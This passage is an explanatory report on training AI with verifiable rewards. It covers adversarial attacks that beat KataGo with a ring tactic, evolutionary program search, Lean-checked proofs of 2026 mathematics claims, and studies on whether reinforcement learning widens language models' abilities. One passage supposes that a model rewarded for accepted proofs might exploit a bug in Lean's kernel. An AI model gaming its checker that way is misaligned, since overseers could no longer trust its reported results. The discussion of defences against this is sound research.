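
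In the most effective attack, the attacker lets KataGo surround a small group of the attacker's stones, so that KataGo's stones form a ring. The attacker then slowly surrounds the ring. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save, and loses a large part of the board at once. The method also worked on other superhuman programs that the attackers had never trained against, and Wang and colleagues report that human experts can learn it and win consistently without a computer's help. In early 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, won 14 of 15 games this way against a top program.

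KataGo's developers responded by adding such positions to its training, but the weakness remained. In 2024 several of the same researchers tested three defences: training on hand-made positions, repeated training against new attackers, and a network of a different design. Some of these stopped the known attacks, but none withstood an attacker newly trained against the defended program. Most of the new attacks that worked reliably were variations on the ring.

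The judge made no mistake here. The rules score a lost ring correctly, and the attackers learned from the same win-or-lose result. But two copies of KataGo share the same blind spot, so self-play gave little reward for building or attacking rings, and too few were lost for the program to learn from. Self-play made the program superhuman in the positions it tended to reach. This is a form of the reading in which training never finds some skills, and it can occur far above human level. The failed defences suggest that adding examples of a known failure doesn't necessarily teach the general skill that would prevent the next one.

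### Programs that improve under a scoring program

Evolutionary program search needs only a program that can score a candidate, whereas self-play needs a game with two sides. DeepMind's FunSearch, published in 2023, used this kind of search on the cap set problem, which can be explained with the card game Set. Each card has four features, such as colour and shape, and each feature has three possible values. Three cards form a "set" if every feature is either the same on all three or different on all three. The largest collection of cards containing no set has 20 of the 81 cards. For a version with eight features, which has 3⁸ = 6,561 cards, FunSearch found a collection of 512 cards containing no set, compared with the previous record of 496.

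The researchers wrote the evaluator and most of the program that FunSearch evolved. Their code went through the 6,561 cards in order of priority and took each one that did not complete a set with two cards already taken. The language model wrote only the function that gave each card its priority. Each function's score was the number of cards the program collected using it. Most of the model's suggestions were poor, but the loop could easily discard them and put the better ones into the next prompt. As in AlphaEvolve, the language model itself never changed, so the search as a whole produced the record.

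AlphaEvolve extends the method from one short function to larger programs. Writing an evaluator for it may require more skill than writing the equation checker did. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, subject experts spent many months adjusting their goals and rewards before AlphaEvolve reliably found valid solutions, because they discovered some constraints only when a program broke them. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes using AlphaEvolve to speed up calculations on encrypted data. A human programmer again supplies the evaluator, and only correct programs go back into the pool, since otherwise the search could favour fast programs that give wrong answers.

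Other teams have built their own versions, including OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and DeepEvolve, all listed by Georgiev and colleagues. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on 5 of 9 benchmarks, and beat OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve on 6 of 9 problems under equal conditions. The comparison with AlphaEvolve is looser because the systems were not run with the same budget, but it still suggests that the results do not depend on one company's private system.

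### Proof checkers as a source of reward

A program can check one answer to an equation, such as x = 5, by substituting it back in. The claim that every equation of the form ax + b = c has exactly one solution when a is not zero covers infinitely many cases, so checking it requires a proof. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) explains that a formal proof is one that has passed an exhaustive check down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Lean is a programming language for writing such proofs. A small part of it, the kernel, checks every step and is unaffected by a persuasive style. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* stresses how different this old-fashioned, literal kind of program is from a statistical language model.

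The kernel can therefore supply a reward. In 2022 OpenAI trained a model on its own proofs that Lean had accepted, then had the improved model search for more. The model solved a variety of school competition problems, including two adapted from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). A Go program that plays against itself faces an opponent of equal strength, but a theorem's difficulty doesn't adjust to the prover, so a prover that faces only hard theorems may never earn a reward. To avoid this, OpenAI gave its model statements of varied difficulty.

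DeepMind's AlphaProof, announced in 2024, combined the Lean proof checker with AlphaZero's method. A language model first translated about a million problems from ordinary mathematical language into tens of millions of Lean statements. The prover's network proposed the next steps of a proof, a tree search explored where they led, and Lean checked them. Training then made the steps of successful proofs more likely. AlphaProof tried to disprove statements as well as prove them, so a true theorem mistranslated into a false statement could still be a useful exercise.

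At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including one that only five contestants solved. DeepMind's geometry system solved a fourth, bringing the total to 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. People translated the problems into Lean by hand, and the systems took up to three days on some of them, while contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours. For the hardest problems, AlphaProof also trained during the contest on variants of the problem itself, an example of the self-invented tasks covered in a later section. The result was at the level of very good students and did not exceed what people could do.

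A year later, an OpenAI model scored 35 out of 42 on the 2025 problems, writing its proofs in ordinary language. The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* reports that the model had no proof checker or other tools during the test. Three former IMO medallists graded its proofs. A month earlier, the mathematician Terence Tao had argued that training on such proofs would be impractical because "You can't hire enough humans to grade those". OpenAI described the model as a general reasoning system and did not disclose how it scored proofs in training. The model therefore did not need Lean to solve the problems, but it is unknown whether an exact checker was used in its training.

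### From known answers to open problems

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems with known answers, so a program can mark a model's attempts. When the research institute Epoch AI launched it in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems. QbitAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, had solved 97.6% of a corrected set of 43, and that Epoch had declared the tier saturated. Epoch had found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, which shows that a program that checks against an answer key will mark wrongly when the people who wrote the key made mistakes.

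Open problems have no answer key, so they need a different kind of test. For *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) selected 68 conjectures from the 652 problems of the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős that were still listed as unsolved on a website Bloom runs. A model must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean in a single attempt, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives results for five models. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68, one for $218 and the other for $247, and the other four models solved none.

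Epoch then made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different set-ups, and the total number of solved problems rose to five. The successful attempts cost between $47 and $1,384 each, but all attempts together cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 per solved problem. Most of the money went on problems that Astra never solved, because nobody could tell in advance which ones it could solve. Astra solved one of the five in all six attempts, but two others in only one of three attempts each, so a model can easily fail on a single attempt at a problem it is able to solve.

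The strict judge also makes the task harder. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among a set of points can be exactly one unit apart. The written proof filled 18 pages, but according to Epoch AI the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to prove a deep earlier result that the written proof could cite. A training loop that rewarded only finished Lean proofs would give a correct 18-page argument the same score as nonsense.

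Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) records that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures by October 29, 2026. Many of the solutions came from a single release by OpenAI. This total came within two months of the score of 2 out of 68, so the earlier score showed only what certain models could do on a $300 budget.

### OpenAI's October release

On October 6 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average computing used at the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, its high-end service. The company gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant enough, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. That is about one family of published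 results for every eleven problems. The Indian Express's *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* cites Scientific American's report that nearly every result came from a single AI agent answering a single prompt.

In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) examined the release four days later. OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63% of the 372 problems and special cases of another 27%. About a fifth were counterexamples, and most of the rest were proofs of general statements, which a quick search through cases cannot find. A complete Lean proof accompanied 42% of the results. OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen others, which Leech and colleagues regard as normal for mathematics at this level. The three withdrawn papers had no Lean proofs and shared a sign error, as Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean*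 (2026) explains.

Most of the release therefore rested on written arguments that only people or other models could check. The Lean proofs left a different question open, because Lean confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement at the top of the file but cannot confirm that this statement means what mathematicians meant by the problem. If someone translated "infinitely many primes" as "at least one prime", Lean would accept a one-line proof. In October, Leech and colleagues found that nobody had yet confirmed that these statements matched the original problems. In mid-November, Xena, a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, reported that the necessary tests had still not been done systematically.

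OpenAI's earlier solution to the Navier–Stokes problem shows another kind of mismatch. The problem concerns the equations of fluid flow and is one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. OpenAI released a paper and a Lean proof on September 8. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean code did not correspond to the argument in the paper. Hansen thinks that the code does contain a solution. If he is right, the result stands, but Lean has not checked the paper's argument.

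### Yang–Mills and the Riemann Hypothesis

Two larger claims followed. On October 26 OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, exists as a consistent mathematical object. This is half of another million-dollar problem, and the other half, the mass gap, remains open. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that a committee of five physicists convened by OpenAI said it was satisfied on November 10, after checking that the Lean version of the proof, about a million lines long, corresponded to the problem. The committee did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof, which OpenAI had still not published.

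On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had developed with the company's model, Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and determines how closely the prime numbers follow their expected distribution. His proof was a Lean library of 17 million lines. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it a day later, after four checks that show how much the phrase "checked in Lean" has to cover:

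- The statement of the hypothesis was already in Mathlib, Lean's standard library, where experts had examined it.
- Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same exported proof.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem at the end was exactly Mathlib's statement.
- Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the exported proof.

The last check guards against faults in the judge. Lean's kernel has had a bug that could have allowed a false proof, and a model strongly rewarded for getting proofs accepted might find such a bug before people do. Two of the checkers have formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof, assuming standard set theory. The tests also ran on inert data, so malicious code in the library could not interfere.

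| Result in 2026 | Formal proof | What remained unchecked or unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's ten results, August | all ten | not reported |
| Navier–Stokes, September | yes | the written proof, which differs from the formal one |
| 372 families of results, October | 42% | the other 58%, and systematic tests of the formal proofs |
| Yang–Mills existence, October | yes | the unpublished written proof |
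| Riemann Hypothesis, November | yes | why the proof works, in a form people can read |

The first row refers to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. Quartz (2026) reports that the formal proofs of these ten results, each on a problem unsolved for at least ten years, contained no gaps.

### What caused the results, and how far they extend

AlphaGo Zero disproved the idea of a general cap at human level in 2017, when it became stronger than any human player without copying human moves or learning from human ratings. The 2026 mathematics results show that AI systems can also solve problems that specialists had failed to solve for decades, in a subject far broader than a board game. But these results are weaker evidence about what produced the ability, because OpenAI and Anthropic have not published how they trained the models, whereas DeepMind published AlphaGo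 Zero's training loop.

Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports OpenAI's statement that a model resolved more than 100 open problems "in less than a month of training". The statement doesn't specify what scored the model's attempts, which could have been Lean, answer keys, other models or some mixture. These models also learned from vast amounts of human mathematics in pretraining, so their success doesn't show how much reinforcement learning added. The studies in the next section address this by comparing models before and after reinforcement learning.

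People also chose the problems. Bloom picked the Erdős conjectures, and OpenAI assembled its list of 4,000. Alpöge chose the Riemann Hypothesis and, by his own account, guided the work to a promising approach before Claude "far outpaced" him. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) adds that some of Claude's technical advances went beyond his command of the mathematics. On these accounts, both Alpöge and Claude contributed substantially to the proof.

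A proof checker such as Lean gives the same verdict on a valid proof whether the theorem is important or trivial. In December 2026, outside researchers including Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University noticed that one of OpenAI's proofs settled the problem the model had been given and also a harder one, about the minimum size of certain logical circuits. This account comes from Fraza's *Штучний інтелект OpenAI несподівано розв'язав складну математичну задачу*, a Ukrainian summary of a New Scientist article. If it is right, the system had proved a major result, but people had to recognise its importance.

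In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, the blogger thezvi quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's view that the methods behind the proof should generalise to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test", including AI research itself. Results in Go, program search and formal proof make this plausible for tasks with quick, reliable tests. Measuring a program's speed takes seconds, but no rule determines whether a history of the French Revolution is fair, so the reach of these methods depends on how many tasks have such tests. The training methods are secret, so it is also uncertain how much testing contributed to the proof.

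Even within mathematics, the models' work looks better where a checker exists. Mathematicians at a Royal Society meeting in late October complained of papers that were nearly impossible to follow, according to Hindustan Times. Alpöge said of his own code, "The Lean is full of garbage obviously, but compiles", according to Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*. He attached no written explanation because he did not think he could produce a readable one. The Clay Institute requires publication, at least two years of scrutiny and general acceptance by mathematicians before it awards a prize, and its president told the BBC that the rules date from before AI. OpenAI has promised clearer explanations and better citations in future releases, but Lean cannot score either.

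## Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities to a language model

AlphaGo Zero could not play Go before training, so reinforcement learning must have produced its skill. A language model starts reinforcement learning after pretraining on a vast amount of human text, and it may already be able to solve some of the problems it later gets right. Researchers disagree about what reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the final answer, does to such a model. Some think it teaches the model to solve problems it could not solve before. Others think it only makes the model more reliable at problems it could already solve occasionally, so the base model limits what reinforcement learning can achieve.

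A higher score on an ordinary test is consistent with both views. If a model's accuracy on 100 equations rises from 30% to 60%, the model may have learned to solve 30 new equations, or it may now succeed twice as often on equations it could already sometimes solve.

### Many attempts at each problem

Suppose a model solves a certain equation in 1% of its attempts before training and in 60% afterwards. Researchers separate ability from reliability by giving each model k attempts and counting the problem as solved if at least one attempt is correct. This measure is pass@k. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

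$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

| Attempts allowed (k) | p = 0 | p = 1% | p = 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1% | 60% |
| 10 | 0 | 9.6% | 99.99% |
| 100 | 0 | 63% | almost 100% |
| 1,024 | 0 | 99.997% | almost 100% |

With one attempt, the trained model scores 60 times higher than the base model, but with 1,024 attempts they score almost the same. The score stays at zero only on problems the model never solves. Researchers therefore treat pass@k at large k as a measure of which problems a model can solve at all, and pass@1 as a measure of how reliably it solves them.

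The two measures can rank the same models differently. Imagine 100 problems, each of which the base model solves in 1% of attempts. After training, the model solves 80 of them in 60% of attempts and never solves the other 20. With one attempt per problem, the base model solves 1 problem on average and the trained model solves 48. With 256 attempts, the base model solves about 92 on average, while the trained model still solves only 80. Their pass@k curves cross at about 160 attempts.

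Experimenters don't know p, so they draw n attempts, count the c correct ones, and estimate pass@k as

$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

The fraction is the chance that k attempts picked at random from the n are all wrong. If one of four attempts is correct, a random pair includes it half the time, so the estimated pass@2 is 50%.

### The curves cross

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) applied this measure to a wide range of models. For mathematics, they used Llama-3.1-8B and versions of Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights, and compared each base model with a copy that other developers had trained with GRPO. The six test sets ranged from school word problems to the AIME competition. Each model made 1,024 attempts at each problem in AIME and another competition set, and 128 at each problem in the other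 sets. They gave both versions the same instructions, without worked examples, and let them write up to 16,384 tokens per attempt.

The trained models did better with few attempts, but as the number of attempts grew into the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and overtook them. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-weight base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained copy when each had 128 attempts per problem. On AIME 2024, the seven-billion-weight base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, including all 19 that the trained copy solved. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in two models trained to write programs and in one trained on geometry problems with diagrams. In one group of coding problems, the trained model solved one problem that its starting model had missed, but failed to solve four that the starting model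 had solved.

They also followed a model through training. The table gives its results on 821 competition problems that it did not train on.

| GRPO steps | Solved in one attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The model became almost three times as accurate while the range of problems it could solve shrank by about five points. When the model fails a question in every attempt of a group, GRPO has nothing to reinforce, but training on other questions still changes the weights, and the model can lose a rare way of solving the hard one. Part of the loss occurs because training makes a model's answers more alike. When Yue and colleagues raised the temperature of a trained model until its output was as varied as the base model's, it solved a few more problems but still fewer than the base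 model.

Yue and colleagues' figures do not quite support their claim that base models "consistently" overtake trained ones. They compared six training algorithms, and on MATH500, an easier set of 500 problems, all six produced models that solved slightly more within 256 attempts than the base model. On the 821 harder problems, three of the six did. These differences are about one percentage point or less, which suggests that the range of problems the models could solve barely grew or shrank until training went on for longer.

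They also make the stronger claim that the base model already contains all the reasoning in the trained model's answers. Their evidence is perplexity, a per-token measure of how improbable a text is under a model. The base model's perplexity was no higher on the trained model's solutions than on its own, and often lower. But this test covered two problems, and averaging over tokens can hide a single very improbable step. If a 1,000-token solution depends on one token to which the base model gives a probability of 1 in 10,000, that token raises the perplexity by less than 1%, so the solution's perplexity would look ordinary even though the base model would almost never write it.

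In a talk at NeurIPS, where the paper was a runner-up for best paper, Yue and colleagues added a preliminary test of Magistral Medium, a model they describe as close to the frontier in mid-2025, and reported the same result. They also stated their conclusion more cautiously, as one about "current RLVR in the open-source community". To explain the result, they estimate the number of possible attempts at about 10⁷⁶⁸ for a game of Go and 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ for a long answer by a language model. They argue that a model searching among that many answers would never earn a reward without guidance from pretraining, but that this guidance also keeps it close to solutions it already tends to write.

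### What a stronger teacher adds

Distillation avoids this search. Developers have a stronger model write out solutions and train a weaker model to predict them token by token. The weaker model therefore learns from correct solutions even to problems it has never solved. Yue and colleagues compared a seven-billion-weight Qwen model with two models derived from it, one trained by reinforcement learning and one distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The distilled model solved considerably more problems than the original at every value of k.

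So the original model's weights could hold the extra ability, but reinforcement learning lacked a way to find it. However, distillation can't explain where the ability first came from. DeepSeek-R1 was trained with large-scale reinforcement learning, but it started from a far larger base model, which may already have had the ability.

The benchmark *MATH-Beyond* (Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, 2025) makes the comparison stricter by leaving out problems that a base model can solve. The researchers started with 53,682 competition problems, removed those with ambiguous answers, and kept only problems that a distilled seven-billion-weight model had failed 16 times. They then took a random sample and kept the problems for which o4-mini-high or GPT-5-Mini, two stronger models, reproduced the official answer, to guard against errors in the answer key. That left 184 problems. Twenty-one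 smaller models made 1,024 attempts at each, and on 181 of the problems at least one model failed every attempt.

If a model trained from one of these starting points solves a problem, its starting model failed that problem 1,024 times. The results below also use 1,024 attempts.

| Trained model | Method | Problems the starting model failed | Share now solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | reinforcement learning | 115 | 5% |
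| Nemotron 1.5B, version 1 | reinforcement learning | 115 | 8% |
| Nemotron 1.5B, version 2 | reinforcement learning | 115 | 10% |
| Skywork-OR1 | reinforcement learning | 99 | 21% |
| Qwen3-4B | distillation | 112 | 59% |
| Qwen3-8B | distillation | 116 | 66% |

Mayilvahanan and colleagues acknowledge that the two halves of the table are not directly comparable. The reinforcement-learning models started from models that were already distilled, while the Qwen3 models started from plain base models and had more left to learn from a teacher. The figures in the upper half, though low, may still be too high. If a model solves a problem once in 2,000 attempts on average, it has a 60% chance of failing 1,024 times in a row and a 40% chance of solving the problem in the next 1,024 attempts, with no training in between. Some of the problems counted as newly solved may be of this kind.

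Skywork-OR1's 21% is harder to attribute to luck. Its developers used a higher temperature and a control that kept its answers varied, so it may have explored more. The problems' median difficulty for people is only 4 on a scale of 10, so the benchmark shows where models of up to eight billion weights fail but provides little evidence about the limits of larger ones.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

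A base model that gets an AIME problem right once in 1,024 attempts may only have guessed. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would produce the right answer at least once in 1,024 tries about 64% of the time. If many of the base models' rare successes are guesses, scores that allow a large number of attempts (k) per problem overstate their ability.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, therefore counted an attempt as correct only if both its answer and its reasoning were right. They compared the 32-billion-weight Qwen2.5 base model with a copy that the DAPO team had trained on 17,000 problems. An eight-billion-weight model checked each solution several times, and the researchers inspected doubtful cases themselves. When only answers counted, the base model caught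 up as k grew, as in the earlier study, but when the reasoning also had to be right, the trained model stayed well ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every k up to 1,024. The gap was wider on the 2025 problems, which the base model could not have memorised because they appeared after its training data ended.

The results were weaker on three other sets of problems. On MATH500 and another competition set, the base model could solve nearly everything properly given enough attempts, which left little room for improvement. On Minerva, the trained model showed no gain. Wen and colleagues think this is because the model was trained only on mathematics problems with whole-number answers, while Minerva contains a lot of physics.

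They also explain how a reward for the answer alone can improve the reasoning. Suppose a model reasons soundly in half of its attempts and gets the right answer in 90% of those, but reasons badly in the other half and gets it in only 10%. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the average reward is 0.5. Sound attempts average 0.4 above that, and unsound ones 0.4 below. Lucky guesses still earn a reward, but over many attempts training favours sound reasoning. The argument applies only if the model already produces some sound reasoning on the problem and gets the right answer more often when it does.

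Yue and colleagues had already checked for guessing by reading some solutions themselves. Among the hardest school word problems that the base model got right, 24 of 25 had at least one sound solution. On AIME, after they removed problems that were easy to guess, the figure was 5 of 6 for the base model and 4 of 6 for the trained one. These checks show that some rare successes are not guesses, but six problems are too few to rule out the gap that Wen and colleagues found. Their result depends on a judge model much smaller than the models it assessed, which might reject sound reasoning that a base model sets out badly.

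Programs are harder to guess because they have to pass a set of tests, but studies of coding also disagree. Wen and colleagues found that AceReason-Nemotron-7B solved more problems than its distilled starting model on most of six versions of a coding benchmark, with up to 1,024 attempts. Skywork-OR1 also stayed ahead of the same starting model, and its lead came only from medium and hard problems. Yue and colleagues had found the opposite in other coding models. Guessing can't explain this disagreement, so it probably comes from differences in training.

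### Longer training and unfinished answers

The negative results may all have occurred because training stopped too early. Researchers at Nvidia developed ProRL to test this. They trained a distilled model with 1.5 billion weights for over 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. A penalty kept the model close to a reference copy, which the researchers periodically replaced with a more recent one so that the model could keep changing. They reported that the trained model solved some problems that the starting model failed in every attempt. The gains were largest on tasks where the starting model was weak.

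The Nemotron models in the MATH-Beyond table were trained with ProRL. The first version solved 9 of the 115 problems, and the second, which had more training, solved 11. Prolonged training therefore extended the boundary a little on competition mathematics, but it took a lot of compute. The gains on logic puzzles were larger, which is consistent with this result because the distilled starting model had already been trained on many worked solutions in mathematics and may have been trained on few for the puzzles.

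Both sides may also have mistaken a change in length for a change in ability. A model that runs out of tokens before giving an answer scores zero. If it would be right every time but finishes only half its answers within the limit, learning to write more briefly would double its score without teaching it any mathematics. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, separated this effect from the others in 20 publicly released models with between 1.5 and 32 billion weights. Each model and its starting model, which could already write long reasoning, made eight attempts at sets of physics and mathematics problems. Yang split each change in accuracy into three parts:

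- finishing, or giving an answer before the tokens run out
- reliability, or being right more often once finished
- reach, or solving problems on which the starting model finished all eight attempts and got every one wrong, minus the reverse

With limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, finishing within the limit accounted for 82% of the change. On the problems where the trained models had gained most at 4,000 tokens, the starting models scored 44% and the trained models 68% at that limit. With a limit of 64,000 tokens, the starting models scored 80%. When the starting model had enough tokens, most of the gain came from reliability. Reach added at most 2.1 percentage points on each of the four problem sets.

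Yang then examined physics problems that only the trained model had solved. Of 121 such problems, the starting model solved 87 when given 56 more attempts. Another 22 turned out differently when both models tried again, and 9 differed only in how the answer was written. That left 3 real differences between the models, plus 2 from a further 23 problems. Eight attempts are too few to show that a model cannot solve a problem.

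Yang also had a language model look for the decisive step in solutions where the trained model did better, and then search for that step in the starting model's other attempts. On problems that the starting model had already solved at least once, the search found all 26 decisive steps, which was almost guaranteed. On problems that the starting model had never solved, though some of its attempts were unfinished, the search found all but 1 of 57. The starting models could apparently produce the individual steps but did not carry them through to the right answer.

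The definition of reach matters a great deal for ProRL. On the physics problems, with answers limited to the 8,000 tokens used in its training, its second version gained only by finishing its answers. Counting every problem the starting model never solved as new, even if it left some attempts unfinished, raises the second version's reach to 6.7 points. A model that always runs out of tokens has not solved the problem, and finishing within the limit is partly a skill, though a critic can attribute these gains to brevity.

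### Teaching at the boundary

If reinforcement learning stalls because the model never solves the hardest problems, a few example solutions might restart it. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this on five models with seven or eight billion weights. They sorted the training problems by how many attempts a model needed for its first success, up to a limit of 256. In each round of training, a stronger model wrote solutions to between 20 and 43 problems. The model being trained had first solved some of these after slightly more than 32 attempts, and had not reliably solved the rest within 256. It learned to imitate the solutions, then went through ordinary reinforcement learning (GRPO) on a range of problems chosen to suit its level. The researchers ran three such rounds, and each time they measured again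 the limit of what the model could solve.

The share of problems solved within 256 attempts rose by 9.8 percentage points on average, while GRPO alone lowered it by 0.5 points. Across all five models, the number of unsolved test problems fell from 538 to 350. The trained models solved 226 of those 538, so about 38 of the remaining 350 were problems the starting models had solved.

This is the largest shift in the boundary that any of these studies measured, but it isn't clear that reinforcement learning caused it. The method includes some distillation, and Cai and colleagues did not report results for a model trained on the teacher's solutions alone. Some starting scores are also surprisingly low. Qwen3-8B solved only 20% of MATH500 in one attempt, although it is one of the distilled models that did so well on MATH-Beyond. If the starting models ran out of tokens or presented their answers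 badly, part of the improvement could be finishing in Yang's sense. On Qwen3-8B, GRPO alone raised the share of AIME 2025 problems solved within 256 attempts from 12% to 37%, slightly more than the full method did. The paper also gives two different single-attempt scores on MATH500 for one trained model, 63.9% and 46.1%. The results at 256 attempts are more consistent, but they need independent replication.

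### Agents that can look things up

All these models answered questions without outside help. An agent can search for information, read the result and decide what to look for next. To find the nationality of a film's director, for example, it has to identify the director before it can search for that person. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* extends pass@k to such tasks by limiting the number of attempts, k, and the number of searches in each attempt, T. More attempts with one search each cannot replace a second search that depends on the result of the first.

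In the experiment, researchers trained one copy of a seven-billion-parameter model with GRPO on 200 questions and another to imitate expert solutions to the same questions. Each copy then made 64 attempts at each of 300 test problems, with up to five searches in settings that allowed searching.

| 100 problems of each kind | Before training | After imitation | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no searching | 84 | 89 | 84 |
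| Two independent searches | 82 | 85 | 86 |
| Second search depends on the first | 77 | 73 | 81 |

On the last kind of question, the GRPO model did slightly worse than its starting model with one attempt (33.5% against 36.3%) but better from about four attempts onwards. Yue and colleagues had found the reverse, with the trained model ahead at few attempts but losing that lead as attempts increased. The GRPO model solved five questions that its starting model did not, and failed one that its starting model solved.

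Those numbers are small. If each of the six questions were equally likely to go either way, a split at least as uneven as five to one would occur about 22% of the time. The mathematics results give some idea of the noise, since the model had no training in mathematics but still gained three problems and lost three. The evidence for a difference between the two kinds of training is stronger. The model trained with GRPO solved nine questions that the model trained by imitation missed, and missed only one that the other solved. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 2% of the time.

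Imitation narrowed the agent's behaviour. In 64 attempts at a question, the agent tried about 40 different sequences of searches before training, about 46 after GRPO, and only 15 after imitation. Learning from demonstrations therefore doesn't always extend a model's boundary as distillation did in mathematics. Whether it does depends on how much in the demonstrations is new to the model and how much of the model's own variety they replace.

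The GRPO agent mostly learned to make better use of what its searches found. It did not learn to make longer chains of searches, since both it and the starting model stopped benefiting after the second search. The paper describes this as reweighting, in which training makes some of the model's existing strategies more common, but also counts the result as an expansion of ability. Most of the dispute is about whether both descriptions can be true.

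### Putting known skills together

Suppose a solution needs six steps and the model gets each one right 10% of the time. It will complete all six once in a million attempts on average. If training on shorter problems raises its success rate on each step to 90%, it will complete all six 53% of the time, even though it could already do each step occasionally before the training.

In 2025 Lifan Yuan and colleagues tested whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills in this way. They taught a language model a set of invented operations on strings of letters, then rewarded it for correctly applying two of them in a row. One operation might reverse a string and another might double every letter. The model learned to handle pairs it had not practised and, less reliably, longer chains than any in its training. This skill carried over to a different kind of task, provided the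 model already knew that task's individual operations. Training the model to predict correct solutions to the same problems did not have these effects.

Because the operations were invented, they could not have appeared in the model's pretraining data, a possibility that experiments with real mathematics cannot rule out. However, such tasks are much simpler than real ones. In their NeurIPS talk, Yue and colleagues cite another controlled study, by Charlie Zhang, Graham Neubig and Xiang Yue, in which pretraining covered problems with 2 to 10 operations. They conclude from it that reinforcement learning should use problems at the edge of what a model can do, and that a varied set of problems could let the model build up skills in stages. Whether reinforcement learning moves the boundary of a model's abilities is therefore partly a question of where suitable problems come from, which a later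 section discusses.

### Does one success in a million count?

Even a very poor model would solve almost any problem with unlimited attempts, so the result of a test depends on how many attempts it allows. Yue and colleagues argue that 128 or 1,024 is a realistic number. In their tests the models also drew only from the likeliest tokens, those that together make up 95% of the probability, so some solutions were impossible. But a model that fails in every attempt may still be able to solve the problem. Cai and colleagues calculate that a model with no success in 256 attempts could still have a success rate of up to about 1.2%, at the usual 95% level of confidence. For 1,024 attempts the limit is about 0.3%.

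Marking errors can make reinforcement learning seem to add more ability than it does. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found seven ways in which common checking programs reject correct answers, such as reading only the first of several boxed numbers or requiring the word "Answer". Base models often ignore the expected format, so a strict checker can underestimate their ability, and reinforcement learning then partly teaches them to write answers in a form the checker accepts.

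Whether a model "has" an ability that it shows once in a million attempts depends on what someone could do with it. At 10,000 tokens per attempt, a million attempts would take 10 billion tokens for one problem. They would also have to pick out the one correct answer from 999,999 wrong ones. A proof checker can do that, but most questions people ask have no such checker. A model that succeeds 60% of the time is useful even without one.

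Even if a model could already produce a correct answer before training, that alone does not show that training added no ability. In Go, a program that plays random legal moves has some chance of producing any game that AlphaGo Zero won. With about 250 legal moves to choose from and 100 moves to make, the chance of producing a particular one is about 1 in 10²⁴⁰. Training raised the probability of good moves and lowered that of bad ones, which is reweighting in the same sense as for language models, but nobody concludes that the random player already knew how to play Go. The two cases differ in how far the probabilities moved. In most of the language-model studies, the trained model became reliable at problems that its starting model solved perhaps once in ten or a hundred attempts. AlphaGo Zero's probabilities moved much further because each improvement made slightly harder games winnable.

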